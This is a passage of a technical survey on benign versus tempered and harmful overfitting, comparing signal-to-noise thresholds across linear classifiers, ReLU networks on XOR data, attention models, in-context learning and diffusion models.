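A linear classifier can fit the labels in two ways. It can store the noise of all n examples, which takes a weight vector of squared length about n, or it can use the signal for every example and store extra noise only for the k wrong labels, which takes a squared length of about 1/γ + k. If γ is at least 1/k, the second squared length is of order k, which is far less than n when few labels are wrong. A classifier whose length is within a constant factor of the minimum is then too short to store the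 noise of every example, so it must use the signal.

Now write w = a·v + z, with z perpendicular to v. On a new input the signal contributes √γ·a, which is at least a constant, and the stored noise contributes a random number of size about ‖z‖/√d. Since ‖z‖² is at most of order k, the squared ratio of the two is at least of order d/k. For the network, the theorem states that if d exceeds a constant times n, k is at most a small multiple of α²n and γ is at least a constant times 1/k, the test error is at most

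exp(−C·α²d/k).

A stronger signal cannot improve this by much. On each mislabelled example, the noise must outweigh a signal contribution of √γ·a. The singular values bound the sum of the squared noise contributions over the k such examples by a constant times ‖z‖², so ‖z‖² is at least of order k·γa². The squared ratio is therefore at most of order d/k, and Karhadkar and colleagues prove that the test error is at least exp(−C·d/(αk)). The limit on R given earlier for the linear classifiers is of the same order, about d/(4k) when a small share of labels is flipped.

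The ceiling also limits how benign the overfitting can be. If d is a fixed multiple of n and a fixed share of labels is wrong, d/k stays constant, and so does the test error. Reducing the error to ε requires d of order n·log(1/ε). The error may be negligible at d/n = 100, but it tends to zero only if d/n keeps growing.

When γ is at most of order α³/d, overfitting is harmful and the test error is at least 1/8. The signal is then too weak to fit the labels, so the noise has to fit all n of them and ‖z‖² is at least of order n. The proof's only bound on a is the length of w, which is of order √n. If √(γd) is small, the stored noise outweighs the signal on new inputs.

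### The gap and the earlier threshold

The two theorems do not cover any γ between 1/d and 1/k. The threshold for linear classifiers and ReLU networks was n·d·SNR⁴ = 1, or γ ≈ 1/√(nd). This value always lies in the gap, because k ≤ n < d. The table applies the hand calculation for a maximum-margin linear classifier to n = 1,000, d = 100,000 and k = 50.

| γ | Equal to | SNR | n·SNR² | New inputs misclassified |
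|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1/d | 0.003 | 0.01 | 46% |
| 0.0001 | 1/√(nd) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.001 | 1/n | 0.03 | 1 | practically none |
| 0.02 | 1/k | 0.14 | 20 | practically none |

The gap covers a factor of 2,000 in γ, but most of the fall in error happens within a factor of ten or so around 1/√(nd), which suggests that the gap comes from the proofs. At the lower end, the proof of the harmful case allows the whole length of w, about √n, to lie along v. The hand calculation gives a component along v of only about n√γ, which is much smaller when γ is below 1/n. At the upper end, the condition γ ≥ 1/k ensures that using the signal adds no more to the length of w than fitting the wrong labels does. This comparison seems to work for γ as low as a multiple of 1/n, though with a weaker error bound of exp(−C·dγ).

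If d and k are both fixed multiples of n, then 1/d, 1/√(nd) and 1/k are all of order 1/n and the gap is only a constant factor. The gap widens as d/n grows. At d = n² it runs from 1/n² to at least 1/n, with the threshold at n^(−3/2). Kou and colleagues' result applies in this gap, where n·SNR² is small and the network fits its training set mostly through noise. In the benign case of Karhadkar and colleagues, n·SNR² is at least of order n/k, so the network fits the correct labels mainly through the signal. Both theorems describe benign overfitting, but they therefore describe it in different kinds of trained network.

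### What a bias term changes

Most classifiers in practice add a bias, an adjustable constant, to ⟨w, x⟩. The bias acts like an extra coordinate that raises every overlap between noise vectors by 1. Random overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel, but this increase is the same for every pair.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* controls the shared overlap by adding a condition on tr(Σ), the sum of the noise variances over all directions. In the most favourable case its theorem covers, tr(Σ) must exceed order n², or n²/p if a fraction p of the labels is wrong. When the noise is equally strong in every coordinate, the conditions for a classifier without a bias term already imply this.

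The extra condition matters when the variances fall off quickly. In the earlier example with a million coordinates and variances k^(−3/4), the variances sum to 123. The bias then adds about 0.8% of a noise vector's squared length to every overlap, so over 100 examples it can add up to 0.8 of the squared length. With equal variances that total is 0.0001. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a sharper proof might remove part of the extra condition.

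A bias can also play the part of μ when the constant coordinate is the only feature that all the examples share. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, study this case with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The true label is always +1, and a share p of the training labels is flipped to −1. For d above order n², up to logarithms, and small p, they prove that the error of a two-layer ReLU network with nearly the maximum margin falls exponentially with d. The proof again compares the squared weights needed for two ways of fitting the data. Fitting every +1 label through its own noise needs order n in total, while using large biases and storing noise for the flipped examples needs only order pn.

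The guarantee fails for networks without biases. If such a network fits even one flipped label, it misclassifies at least half of all inputs when it has two neurons, and at least a fraction 2^(−M) of them when it has M neurons.

### Many coordinates, few examples

The width of the network hardly matters in these theorems, because the excess capacity comes from the length of the inputs. Kou and colleagues only need the width m to exceed a multiple of log n, and the result of Karhadkar and colleagues holds for any width. When Kornowski and colleagues trained networks with 50 and 3,000 neurons on 500 examples, in 250, 2,000 and 10,000 dimensions, the error curves for the two widths were almost the same. Width matters in only one of Kornowski and colleagues' theorems, which needs d to exceed the fourth power of both width and sample size, and they attribute this condition to the proof technique.

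For a fixed input dimension d, the condition d ≥ n² limits the number of examples n to about √d. Inputs with 10,000 coordinates allow about 100 examples, and inputs with a million allow about 1,000. The theorems therefore describe learning from few examples in very high dimension, and they don't cover most of the usual learning curve, in which d is fixed and n grows.

Two standard image data sets show the distance: CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

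| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates per image, d | 784 | 3,072 |
| Training images, n | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| d/n | 0.013 | 0.061 |
| Largest n with n² ≤ d | 28 | 55 |
| d needed for d = n² | 3.6 billion | 2.5 billion |

Restricting CIFAR-10 to two of its ten classes leaves 10,000 images, still more than three times d. Both data sets also fail the condition of Karhadkar and colleagues, who leave open the case of lower-dimensional data that is not linearly separable.

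CIFAR-10 has more images than input coordinates, so the noise vectors cannot be linearly independent, and a linear rule cannot store each one separately. Yet Mallinar and colleagues trained networks that perfectly fit CIFAR-10 with flipped labels. Such a network must vary its output nonlinearly around individual images, which the signal–noise decomposition with near-orthogonal noise does not describe.

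Applying the ratio to MNIST anyway gives a misleadingly good forecast, because the ratio leaves out the harm that wrong labels do when d is small. For MNIST, n·SNR² is about 77(‖μ‖/σ_p)², so the forecast is that the network would learn mainly the signal whenever ‖μ‖ exceeds about σ_p/9.

### Effective dimension

One might hope that the coordinate count d is the wrong measure for real data. The overlap of two noise vectors relative to their squared length is 1/√d only when every direction has the same variance. In general it is about √tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ), where tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared variances. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) uses the inverse of this ratio to show that training inputs are nearly perpendicular. We can therefore define the effective dimension of the noise as

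r = tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²),

which equals d when the variances are equal. For Cao, Gu and Belkin, one of the conditions for general noise is that tr(Σ) exceed a constant times n·√tr(Σ²), which means that r must exceed order n².

Replacing d with r makes the comparison worse, because r is never larger than d. For 3,072 directions, r is about 1,390 if the variances fall like k^(−1/2) and about 45 if they fall like 1/k. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, which concentrates the variance in relatively few directions, so r should be well below the pixel count.

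A more generous definition of effective dimension leaves out the strongest directions. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) summarises earlier work on linear regression, in which overfitting can be benign if a few directions contain most of the target and the remaining directions have a large effective dimension, meaning many directions of similar variance. The model then predicts from the strong directions, and the others absorb the label noise. But there are at most d remaining directions, so for raw pixels their effective dimension is still below n.

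### Tempered overfitting

In low dimension, wrong labels usually cause limited harm that does not disappear with more data, which is called tempered overfitting. Kornowski and colleagues show why for inputs on a line. They draw n points uniformly at random from an interval, all with true label +1, and flip each training label with probability p. They prove that if the trained network is a local optimum of the maximum-margin problem, and a flipped point has two correctly labelled neighbours, the network's output runs in a straight line from −1 at the flipped point to +1 at each neighbour. The output crosses zero halfway, so the network misclassifies the half of each gap nearest the flipped point.

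The average gap has length 1/n, and about p(1 − p)²n points are of this kind, so their combined error is about p(1 − p)², or 8% for p = 0.1. This doesn't depend on n, because more data makes each wrong region smaller but adds wrong regions at the same rate. Kornowski and colleagues prove that the total error is proportional to p. Gradient descent may end at a point that meets only the first-order conditions for an optimum, and they prove that the error at every such point lies between multiples of p⁵ and √p.

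High dimension prevents this harm because a new input is almost never close to a training example, so the spike that fits a wrong label affects almost no new predictions.

The same effect appears in any fixed dimension if the network favours smooth functions. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* considers functions that fit noisy labels exactly while keeping their derivatives nearly as small as possible. Such a function takes the wrong value at a noisy point and cannot change abruptly, so it is also wrong in a small ball around that point. A fixed share of the points are noisy, and the balls around them together fill a fixed share of the space, so the excess error stays above a positive constant however large n becomes.

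Copying the label of the nearest training example is a simple benchmark. If the true labels are easy to learn, this rule's test error approaches 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for p = 0.1, or 8 points above the Bayes error. Interpolating networks behave similarly in experiments. Mallinar and colleagues trained networks to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart in photographs of house numbers, with some training labels flipped. When the networks fitted every label, their error on correctly labelled test images rose almost linearly with p, and this relationship stopped changing as n grew. When the researchers stopped training at the best earlier point, the error approached zero even with many wrong labels.

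The error changes gradually between low and high dimension. Kornowski and colleagues trained networks on 500 and 2,000 examples while increasing d. The error was roughly proportional to the flip rate p for small d, and moved towards zero as d grew relative to n. With 500 examples the theorem needs d of order 250,000, but the error was already small at far lower dimensions. For flip rates close to one half, however, the error remained well above zero at every dimension they tried.

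Proofs of tempered overfitting no longer require one-dimensional inputs. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) covers deep threshold networks with binary weights and does not require d to be very high or very low. It shows that the smallest network that fits the labels overfits in a tempered way, and that a randomly drawn network that fits them usually does too. The number of weights needed to fit n labels is roughly n times the binary entropy of the flip rate p, or about 470 weights for 1,000 examples at p = 0.1. At one bit per weight, this equals the 0.47 bits per example that any interpolating learner has to store. For regression, *Deep lifts* (2026) gives a risk bound that levels off in proportion to the share of corrupted labels.

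### Whether hidden layers supply the missing dimensions

A hidden layer can have far more coordinates than the input, so the noise vectors of different examples might be nearly perpendicular to each other there even if they are not in the pixels. Kernel regression can be used to test this, because it is linear regression on a fixed and possibly infinite list of features. Very wide networks train this way in the kernel regime.

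Mallinar and colleagues calculate the limit of the test error as n grows, using an approximation from statistical physics that agrees with their simulations. The limit depends on how fast the variances of the features fall. If the i-th feature has variance i^(−α) with α above 1, and the label noise has variance σ², the mean squared error tends to ασ² instead of the best possible σ², so overfitting is tempered. Much faster decay makes it catastrophic. Slower decay, close to 1/i, makes it benign, but they know of no standard kernel in fixed dimension that decays this slowly.

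The effective dimension explains the middle case. If we leave out the n strongest features, the effective dimension of the rest is about n(2α − 1)/(α − 1)², which is 3n for α = 2 and 120n for α = 1.1. For a given α, it grows only in proportion to n, even though there are infinitely many features. In the result of Karhadkar and colleagues, a fixed ratio of d to n likewise left a fixed error.

For very wide ReLU networks in the kernel regime, α is 1 + 1/d, where d is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie, not the number of pixels. Label noise therefore adds σ²/d to the error, which is 10% of the noise variance for d = 10. If d were 784 for MNIST, the number of pixels in each image, the extra error would be about 0.13%, and hidden features would make the comparison nearly valid. If the images varied along only 20 independent directions, the extra error would be 5%.

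Trained image classifiers do much worse than this. In the experiments of Mallinar and colleagues, each additional percentage point of flipped labels added about one point of test error. They suggest that classification is more sensitive to noise than regression, but do not explain why the slope is one. Their networks learn features, which the kernel formula does not allow for. Learned features also make it harder to apply the theorems to a hidden layer. The layer's weights depend on the training inputs, so its response to the noise in a training image can follow a different distribution from its response to the noise in a new one. The proofs assume that the two distributions are the same.

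## XOR data and attention models

In the theorems so far, a single vector μ separates the two classes, so a linear classifier using μ would be enough. Researchers have since looked for the same thresholds in attention models and on data that no linear classifier can separate, such as XOR data. On XOR data, the condition is still that n·d·SNR⁴ exceeds a constant. In attention models, the boundary usually depends on n·SNR² because of how attention handles noise.

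### Data that no linear classifier can sort

XOR ("exclusive or") depends only on whether two yes-or-no values agree. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) builds it into the two-patch model by replacing μ with two perpendicular vectors, a and b. The signal patch of an example with label +1 is a + b or −(a + b), with equal probability. With label −1 it is a − b or −(a − b). The noise patch is Gaussian and perpendicular to both vectors, and a fraction p of the labels is flipped.

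Every input is as likely as its negative, and both have the same label. A linear rule that is right on one is wrong on the other, so its test error is one half whatever its weights. For example, the averaging classifier's weights are the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The patches a + b and −(a + b) cancel in this average, leaving only noise from the training inputs. In high dimension, the classifier still fits the training labels through this noise.

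Meng and colleagues train the same ReLU network as Kou and colleagues, under almost the same conditions, including d above order n². The signal strength ‖μ‖ is the length of a + b, which equals that of a − b. Their bounds have the same form. When n·d·SNR⁴ is above a constant, the test error is at most p plus a term that shrinks exponentially in n·d·SNR⁴. When n·d·SNR⁴ is below a smaller constant, the test error exceeds p by at least a fixed amount. Linear classifiers have this threshold too, so XOR changes only the constants.

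A ReLU network can learn XOR data because each neuron responds to one side of a direction at a time. If a neuron's output counts towards label +1 and its starting weights have a positive inner product with a + b, it responds to examples that contain a + b, ignores those that contain −(a + b), and grows along a + b. A neuron that starts on the other side grows along −(a + b), so together these neurons cover both. Examples with ±(a − b) have the opposite label and push each neuron's component along a − b towards zero from either side, so that component stays about as small as it was at the start.

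Each neuron learns its signal from a quarter of the training set instead of half, and only half the neurons in a group respond to any given signal patch. The signal's contribution to the output is therefore roughly a quarter of what it was, while the stored noise is unchanged. Since n·d·SNR⁴ measures the square of the signal-to-noise ratio in the output and is proportional to n, the network needs about sixteen times as many examples to reach the same accuracy.

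The theorem's one new condition is that cos θ is below 1/2, where θ is the angle between the signals a + b and a − b. If a and b differ in length, these signals are not perpendicular, and examples of one class interfere with what the neurons learn from the other. The interference is proportional to cos θ. In the proof, the steepness of the loss on any two examples differs by a factor of at most about 2, so the interference cannot outweigh that learning if cos θ is below 1/2.

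A second theorem allows cos θ to come within order 1/√n of 1. Its condition for small test error is that ‖μ‖⁴(1 − cos θ)² exceeds order m²σ_p⁴d, which no longer includes n. This is because the initialisation is much larger, with σ₀ about nm/(σ_p·d). The random initial weights then produce a response to fresh noise of about nm/√d, far above the √(n/d) from stored noise. The signal contributes about n·SNR², so n cancels from the ratio of signal to noise in the output.

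The simulations support this explanation. Meng and colleagues used cos θ = 0.8, which the first theorem does not cover, but kept σ₀ at 0.01. With 10% flipped labels and d = 200, they varied n from 4 to 598 and d/‖μ‖⁴ from 0.1 to 10. When they plotted n against d/‖μ‖⁴, lines of equal test accuracy were straight, as expected if accuracy depends on n·d·SNR⁴. The same held with n = 80 and d between 10 and 406. Most of these settings are far from satisfying d > n², and many have more examples than dimensions, so the rule seems to hold well outside the conditions of the proof.

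Meng and colleagues also suggest that their network needs fewer examples than kernel methods. If signal and noise per coordinate are both of order 1, their condition requires n to grow faster than d, while kernels need more than order d² examples on a related XOR task. They call the comparison informal because the data differ. Another problem is that their theorem assumes d > n², so it does not cover training sets larger than d.

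### Fitting first and generalising later

On XOR data, a network can also fit its training set before it starts to generalise. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, add the noise to the signal, as in the mixture model. The inputs form four Gaussian clouds, labelled +1 if centred at ±μ₁ and −1 if centred at ±μ₂, and a small constant share of the labels is flipped.

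After one step of gradient descent, the ReLU network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and its test error is close to one half. From a constant multiple of n^0.01 steps until √n steps, it still fits every training label, but its error on correctly labelled test data is almost zero. This delayed generalisation is called grokking, a name from 2022 experiments with small transformers.

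The first step is large compared with the starting weights, so it sets each neuron's weights to a label-weighted sum of the training examples that activated the neuron, about half of them. Because ReLU satisfies φ(z) − φ(−z) = z, the nonlinearity disappears when the network adds up neurons with positive and negative output signs. This leaves the averaging classifier, in which opposite clouds cancel.

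Individual neurons are less balanced than their sum. At the start, a typical neuron responds to slightly more examples from one of the clouds at μ₁ and −μ₁ than from the other, by a margin of order √n. This imbalance determines which cloud's centre the neuron aligns with in later steps. In neurons that count towards label +1, the component along that centre grows in proportion to the number of steps. In neurons that count towards label −1, it grows more slowly by a factor of about √n, ignoring logarithms.

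These theorems do not locate a threshold. Their assumptions, which together force d to be of order n⁵, put n·d·SNR⁴ above n^2.02, or more than a million for n = 1,000. The signal is therefore easily strong enough, yet the network still passes through a stage where it predicts no better than chance. The guarantee ends after √n steps, about 32 for n = 1,000, because the proof requires all examples to have nearly the same loss. Xu and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier analysis of the same data at a higher SNR. In that analysis, the network reached perfect accuracy on clean test data while its training error stayed near the share of flipped labels, so it did not overfit.

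### How attention can leave noise out

An attention model splits its input into parts called tokens, scores each one, and uses the softmax function (exponentiate, then divide by the total) to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Its output depends on the weighted average of the tokens, so a noise token with a low score hardly affects the output.

*Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (Magen, Shang and colleagues, 2024) studies the smallest model of this kind. Each input has one signal token, equal to μ₁ or μ₂ depending on the class, and one or more noise tokens. The vectors μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular and have the same length, ‖μ‖. Training adjusts two vectors, q and v. The score ⟨q, x⟩ determines the weight of each token x in an average of the tokens, and the output is the inner product of v with that average. A fraction p of the labels is flipped.

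A short calculation shows why n·SNR² appears here. Suppose the weights v contribute 0.1 on the signal token and 0.9 on the noise token of a training example. The networks in earlier sections add the two and get 1. An attention model averages them and gets something between 0.1 and 0.9, so its output is largest when all its attention is on the noise token. A linear classifier of minimum length always stores some signal, a share of about n·SNR², and that small share can be enough to classify new inputs correctly. Storing a little signal doesn't help an attention model, so the shortest v uses whichever token requires less length to fit the training data.

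Fitting all examples through their signals takes a v of squared length 2/‖μ‖², with one term for each class. Fitting them through their noise takes n/(σ_p²d). The signal route needs a shorter v when n·SNR² exceeds 2, or 2/(1 − p) if the flipped examples must be fitted through their noise anyway. Below that threshold, the signal part of v falls to almost zero for any d, which leaves almost no signal for a large n·d·SNR⁴ to amplify.

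The theorems on maximum-margin solutions are consistent with this calculation. If d is above order n² and n·SNR² is above a large constant, the solution fits every label and has test error near p. The proof shows that moving attention away from the signal token of any clean example would reduce the margin. With two tokens and n·SNR² below a small constant, the solution still fits every label but misclassifies at least 1/16 of clean test inputs.

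Magen and colleagues describe a large enough SNR as necessary and sufficient, but they prove necessity only for maximum-margin solutions. For gradient descent, they prove that it is sufficient after two steps. Both vectors start at zero. The first step gives v a mixture of signal and noise but leaves q at zero, because the output does not yet depend on q. With two tokens, the theorem assumes n·SNR² ≥ 36, so the signal part of the output on a training example is about 18(1 − 2p) times the noise part. After this step, the model classifies the clean examples correctly and the flipped ones wrongly.

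The flipped examples now have the largest losses and dominate the second step. That step stores their noise in v and turns q so that attention moves to the noise token on flipped examples but stays sufficiently on the signal token for the others. The model then fits all labels, and its error on clean test data tends to zero as n and d/n^1.5 grow. The two-step result requires a step size within a window 2% wide. In a simulation with a smaller step size, the same sequence took about 150 steps.

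In a simulation with n = 200, d = 40,000, 5% flipped labels and n·SNR² = 4.5, far below the 36 in the theorem, the model reached benign overfitting after two steps. In a larger experiment with five tokens, d = 900 and 10% flipped labels, the boundary between high and low test accuracy was the curve n·SNR² = 2.1. The calculation above gives 2.2, but it describes maximum-margin solutions and the experiment used gradient descent, so the close match may be partly luck.

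### A vision transformer

An earlier paper, *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), analyses a model closer to those in use, with one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. The attention score from one token to another is the inner product of the first token's query and the second token's key. The value matrix determines what information the layer takes from the tokens. Gradient descent trains the query, key and value matrices from small random weights. The data have one signal token and M − 1 noise tokens, one of which is much stronger than the other noise tokens, and no labels are flipped.

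If n·SNR² is at least of order 1, training reaches a small training loss and a test loss close to zero. If n·SNR² is at most of order 1, the training loss is equally small but the test loss stays of order 1.

The proof again compares how fast the model learns the signal with how fast it memorises noise. Early in training, attention is spread almost evenly over the tokens. During this stage, the value matrix's response to the signal grows in proportion to ‖μ‖², summed over all examples of a class, while its response to a training noise token grows in proportion to σ_p²d for one example. The ratio of the two rates is n·SNR², up to constants. Once the response to the signal is 3M times the response to any noise token, attention on the signal can only rise, which speeds up the learning of the signal.

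In a convolutional network, the activation max(0, z)^q with q > 2 produces a similar feedback, but the head start of the longer patch makes n·SNR^q the deciding quantity. In the attention model, the first stage of training removes the influence of the starting weights before the feedback begins. At SNR = 0.05, ignoring constants, the convolutional network with q = 3 needs 8,000 examples and the attention model needs 400.

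The harmful half of this theorem is weaker than it looks, because it concerns the test loss, which can be of order 1 even if the model classifies every new input correctly. The theorem's conditions on the dimensions together imply that n·d·SNR⁴ is at least n⁵/ε⁴, where ε is the target training loss. At values this large, a linear classifier would make almost no mistakes, even on the harmful side of the boundary. The theorem leaves open whether the attention model makes any. Magen and colleagues also object to the lack of label noise, because they consider such noise essential for testing whether interpolation conflicts with generalisation.

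In simulations with 16 tokens, d = 1,024 and 2 to 20 examples, Jiang and colleagues found that the curve n·SNR² = 1,000 separated test losses above and below 0.2. The constant is far above order 1 because their SNR uses the standard deviation of the weaker noise tokens, 0.2, whereas the strongest noise token had a standard deviation of 4. If we compute SNR from the strongest token, the curve becomes n·SNR² = 2.5, close to the 2.1 for the single-head model. They also trained a two-layer transformer on 3,000 to 8,400 handwritten digits with noise added around the edges. Test loss fell as n and the strength of the image relative to the noise rose, but they did not fit a threshold.

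### Selecting tokens under wrong labels

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, train only the attention scores and keep v fixed at a value that already classifies the signal correctly, so the model can memorise only by changing which tokens it attends to. Each input has one token with the full signal, some with a weak signal, and some with pure noise. One of the weak tokens carries the signal of the wrong class, so the model can fit a flipped label by attending to it.

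Near-zero test error is provably possible whether n·SNR² is above or below 1, as long as SNR² is above order d^(−1/4). When n·SNR² is large, the trained model fits the clean training examples but not those with flipped labels. When n·SNR² is small, it fits both.

Together, the examples push attention towards the signal with a strength of order n‖μ‖², while an example's own noise can pull its attention elsewhere with a strength of order σ_p²d. The averaging classifier has the same boundary, because it fits a flipped label only if the example's own noise outweighs the signal, which happens when (1 − 2p)·n·SNR² is below 1. In both models, n·SNR² determines whether wrong labels are fitted, which is a separate question from whether fitting them does harm.

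Sakamoto and Sato argue, without a full theorem, that overfitting becomes harmful when SNR² falls below order d^(−1/2), because random overlaps between noise vectors then outweigh the signal in the attention scores. This condition is equivalent to d·SNR⁴ < 1, which is the familiar n·d·SNR⁴ without the factor n. They have no result for values between d^(−1/2) and d^(−1/4). Their simulations used n = 20 and 20% flipped labels.

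| d | ‖μ‖ | n·SNR² | n·d·SNR⁴ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 100% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 1,600 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 2,000,000 | 80% | 100% |

The model in the last row fitted exactly the 80% of training labels that were correct. The middle row shows that the boundary can lie somewhat above 1.

When n·SNR² is small, the model groks, generalising long after it fits the training set. A token's attention weight s changes at a rate proportional to s(1 − s), which shrinks as attention concentrates on one token, so the signal's score grows only as n·SNR² times the logarithm of the training time. Reaching a fixed score therefore takes time of order exp(1/(n·SNR²)). This factor is about 22,000 for n·SNR² = 0.1 and about 485 million for 0.05. The time needed to fit the training set does not include this factor.

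On real data, Sakamoto and Sato varied the number of training examples, n, instead of the SNR. They retrained the last attention layer of pre-trained image and text models with 10% of labels flipped. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy stayed near 95% while training loss rose from 0.00 with 20 examples to 0.12 with 1,000, as expected if a larger n·SNR² stops the model from fitting wrong labels. On a set of news articles, training loss stayed at 0.00 and test accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.6%. The theory does not predict this fall, because more examples should favour the signal.

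### Training against an attacker

In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) train the model of Jiang and colleagues on inputs altered by an attacker. At every step, the attacker moves each token by at most τ, in whatever way raises the loss most. The robust test error is the share of new inputs that such an attacker can make the model misclassify.

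For τ up to order ‖μ‖/log d_h, where d_h is the dimension of the queries and keys, training proceeds much as it does without an attacker, and n·SNR² of order 1 is enough for a small robust error. For larger τ, up to some multiple of ‖μ‖, the attack cancels the difference between the signal and noise scores, so attention stays spread evenly over the M tokens and the model is effectively linear. The proof then requires n·SNR² of order 1/ε and M times as many training steps.

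In both cases the clean test error is at most exp(−C‖μ‖²/σ_p²) for some constant C. The bound on the robust error has an extra factor of (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² in the exponent. Zhang and colleagues also prove that every classifier has a robust error of at least 25% once τ reaches ‖μ‖. The two signal tokens are perpendicular and so 1.41‖μ‖ apart, which means an attacker can make them coincide by moving each by 0.71‖μ‖. Every classifier therefore already has a robust error of at least one half once τ reaches 0.71‖μ‖, so the upper bound can hold only for smaller τ.

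Their synthetic experiments used 16 tokens, d = 1,024, 2 to 22 training examples and SNRs from 0.16 to 16, with a main attack strength of 5% of ‖μ‖. A curve of constant n·SNR² separated high from low accuracy, both with and without an attack on the test inputs. They also ran versions on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet images with added noise. They call the condition on n·SNR² necessary, but the theorem proves only that it is sufficient, and their evidence that it is necessary comes from heatmaps of accuracy in these experiments. An attack of 5% falls in the regime of small τ, so the main experiments do not test the claim that the model becomes linear. They tested that claim separately by tracking attention for different values of τ.

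### Wrong labels inside a transformer's context

A transformer can also learn from labelled examples in its input without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. These examples act as the training set, and some of their labels may be wrong. Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, study linear transformers (whose attention has no softmax) trained on many random classification tasks. They prove that in some settings such a model fits every label in its context, including the wrong ones, and still classifies clean new inputs almost optimally.

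Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, tested this theory on a model of the same kind. It applies the averaging classifier to the context examples, but multiplies the new input by a trained matrix W before taking the inner product. The model has no softmax, so signal and noise add up again and n·d·SNR⁴ should govern accuracy.

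Their tasks come from the mixture model with σ_p = 1 and 20 examples in each context. In the runs below they also flipped some of the new inputs' labels, so the best possible accuracy is 80% or 70%. The column for plain averaging comes from the variance calculation for linear classifiers, adjusted for chance variation in the number of flipped labels per context.

| d | Flipped labels | ‖μ‖ | n·d·SNR⁴ | Plain averaging | Measured accuracy |
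|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 20% | 1.35 | 0.04 | 53% | about 50% |
| 1,500 | 20% | 8.97 | 86 | 80% | 80% |
| 500 | 30% | 6.45 | 69 | 68% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 7.94 | 80 | 68% | 63% |

In the second row, the model also fitted 99% of its context labels, so its overfitting was benign. In the first row, it fitted only 75%. Plain averaging would fit nearly all of them, which suggests that W had learned little from tasks with such a weak signal. An imperfect W probably also explains the shortfall in the last row. In-context learning therefore depends on the quality of earlier training as well as on the signal-to-noise ratio within the context.

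Transformers with more layers also tolerate wrong labels. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) flips each label in the context to a random wrong class with probability 30%. It reports accuracy comparable to standard baselines across context sizes, and trained weights with the same structure as without flips. The paper interprets that structure as a mean-shift classifier, which repeatedly moves points towards weighted averages of similar ones. The reported accuracy is on new inputs, so it does not show whether the transformers also fitted the wrong labels.

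## Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to generate new data, such as images, from unlabelled examples. Training adds Gaussian noise to each example and adjusts a network to predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network predicts. The model has memorised training examples if this procedure reproduces them.

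Each time training uses an example x, the network receives αx + βδ, where δ is newly drawn noise and α and β set the noise level. The loss is the squared distance between the network's output and δ, averaged over the examples and over δ. The added noise δ is separate from the noise patch ξ of the two-patch model. The noise patch is a fixed part of one training example, so the model has to learn to generate it along with the signal.

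### Two networks trained on the same data

Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models*, compare a diffusion network with a classifier on two-patch data. Their two classes have perpendicular signals μ₁ and μ₋₁ of equal length, instead of μ and −μ. For each patch x, the diffusion network outputs

(1/√m) · Σ ⟨w, x⟩² w,

where the sum runs over its m neurons. The classifier also squares its inner products, but it adds them up with fixed signs to give a single number.

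The classifier learns mainly one of the two patches. If n·SNR² is above a constant, it reaches a training loss of 0.1 with signal inner products of at least 2 and noise inner products close to zero. If n·SNR² is below a smaller constant, the noise inner products are large and the signal inner products are close to zero.

For the diffusion network, the theorem shows that the path of gradient descent contains a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, at which every neuron satisfies

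|⟨w, μ⟩| / |⟨w, ξᵢ⟩| = Θ(n·SNR²)

for both signals and every training example i. Han and colleagues call this balanced learning. The two inner products are similar in size only when n·SNR² is near one, but their ratio changes smoothly with n·SNR² instead of jumping from one extreme to the other.

### Why the diffusion network learns the noise patch

The difference comes from the loss. A classifier has one output, and once either patch has pushed it to the correct side, the other patch receives almost no gradient. The diffusion network has a separate output for every coordinate, and half of the coordinates belong to the noise patch, so predicting the signal patch perfectly does not change the error on the noise patch.

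Averaging over δ makes this explicit. For each patch x, the squared error is a constant, plus a term that keeps the weights from growing too large, minus the learning term

(4αβ/√m) · Σ ‖w‖²⟨w, x⟩.

The average of this term over the training set depends on the average signal patch, (μ₁ + μ₋₁)/2, and the average noise patch, ξ̄ = (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)/n. Near initialisation, each step adds a multiple of both averages to w. This raises ⟨w, μ₁⟩ in proportion to ‖μ‖²/2 and ⟨w, ξᵢ⟩ in proportion to σ_p²d/n, so the ratio of the two increases is n·SNR²/2. The size of the step does not depend on how strongly the neuron already responds to either patch, so both inner products grow linearly and keep this ratio. In the classifier, each inner product grows in proportion to its current size, so the ratio shifts towards the one that grows faster.

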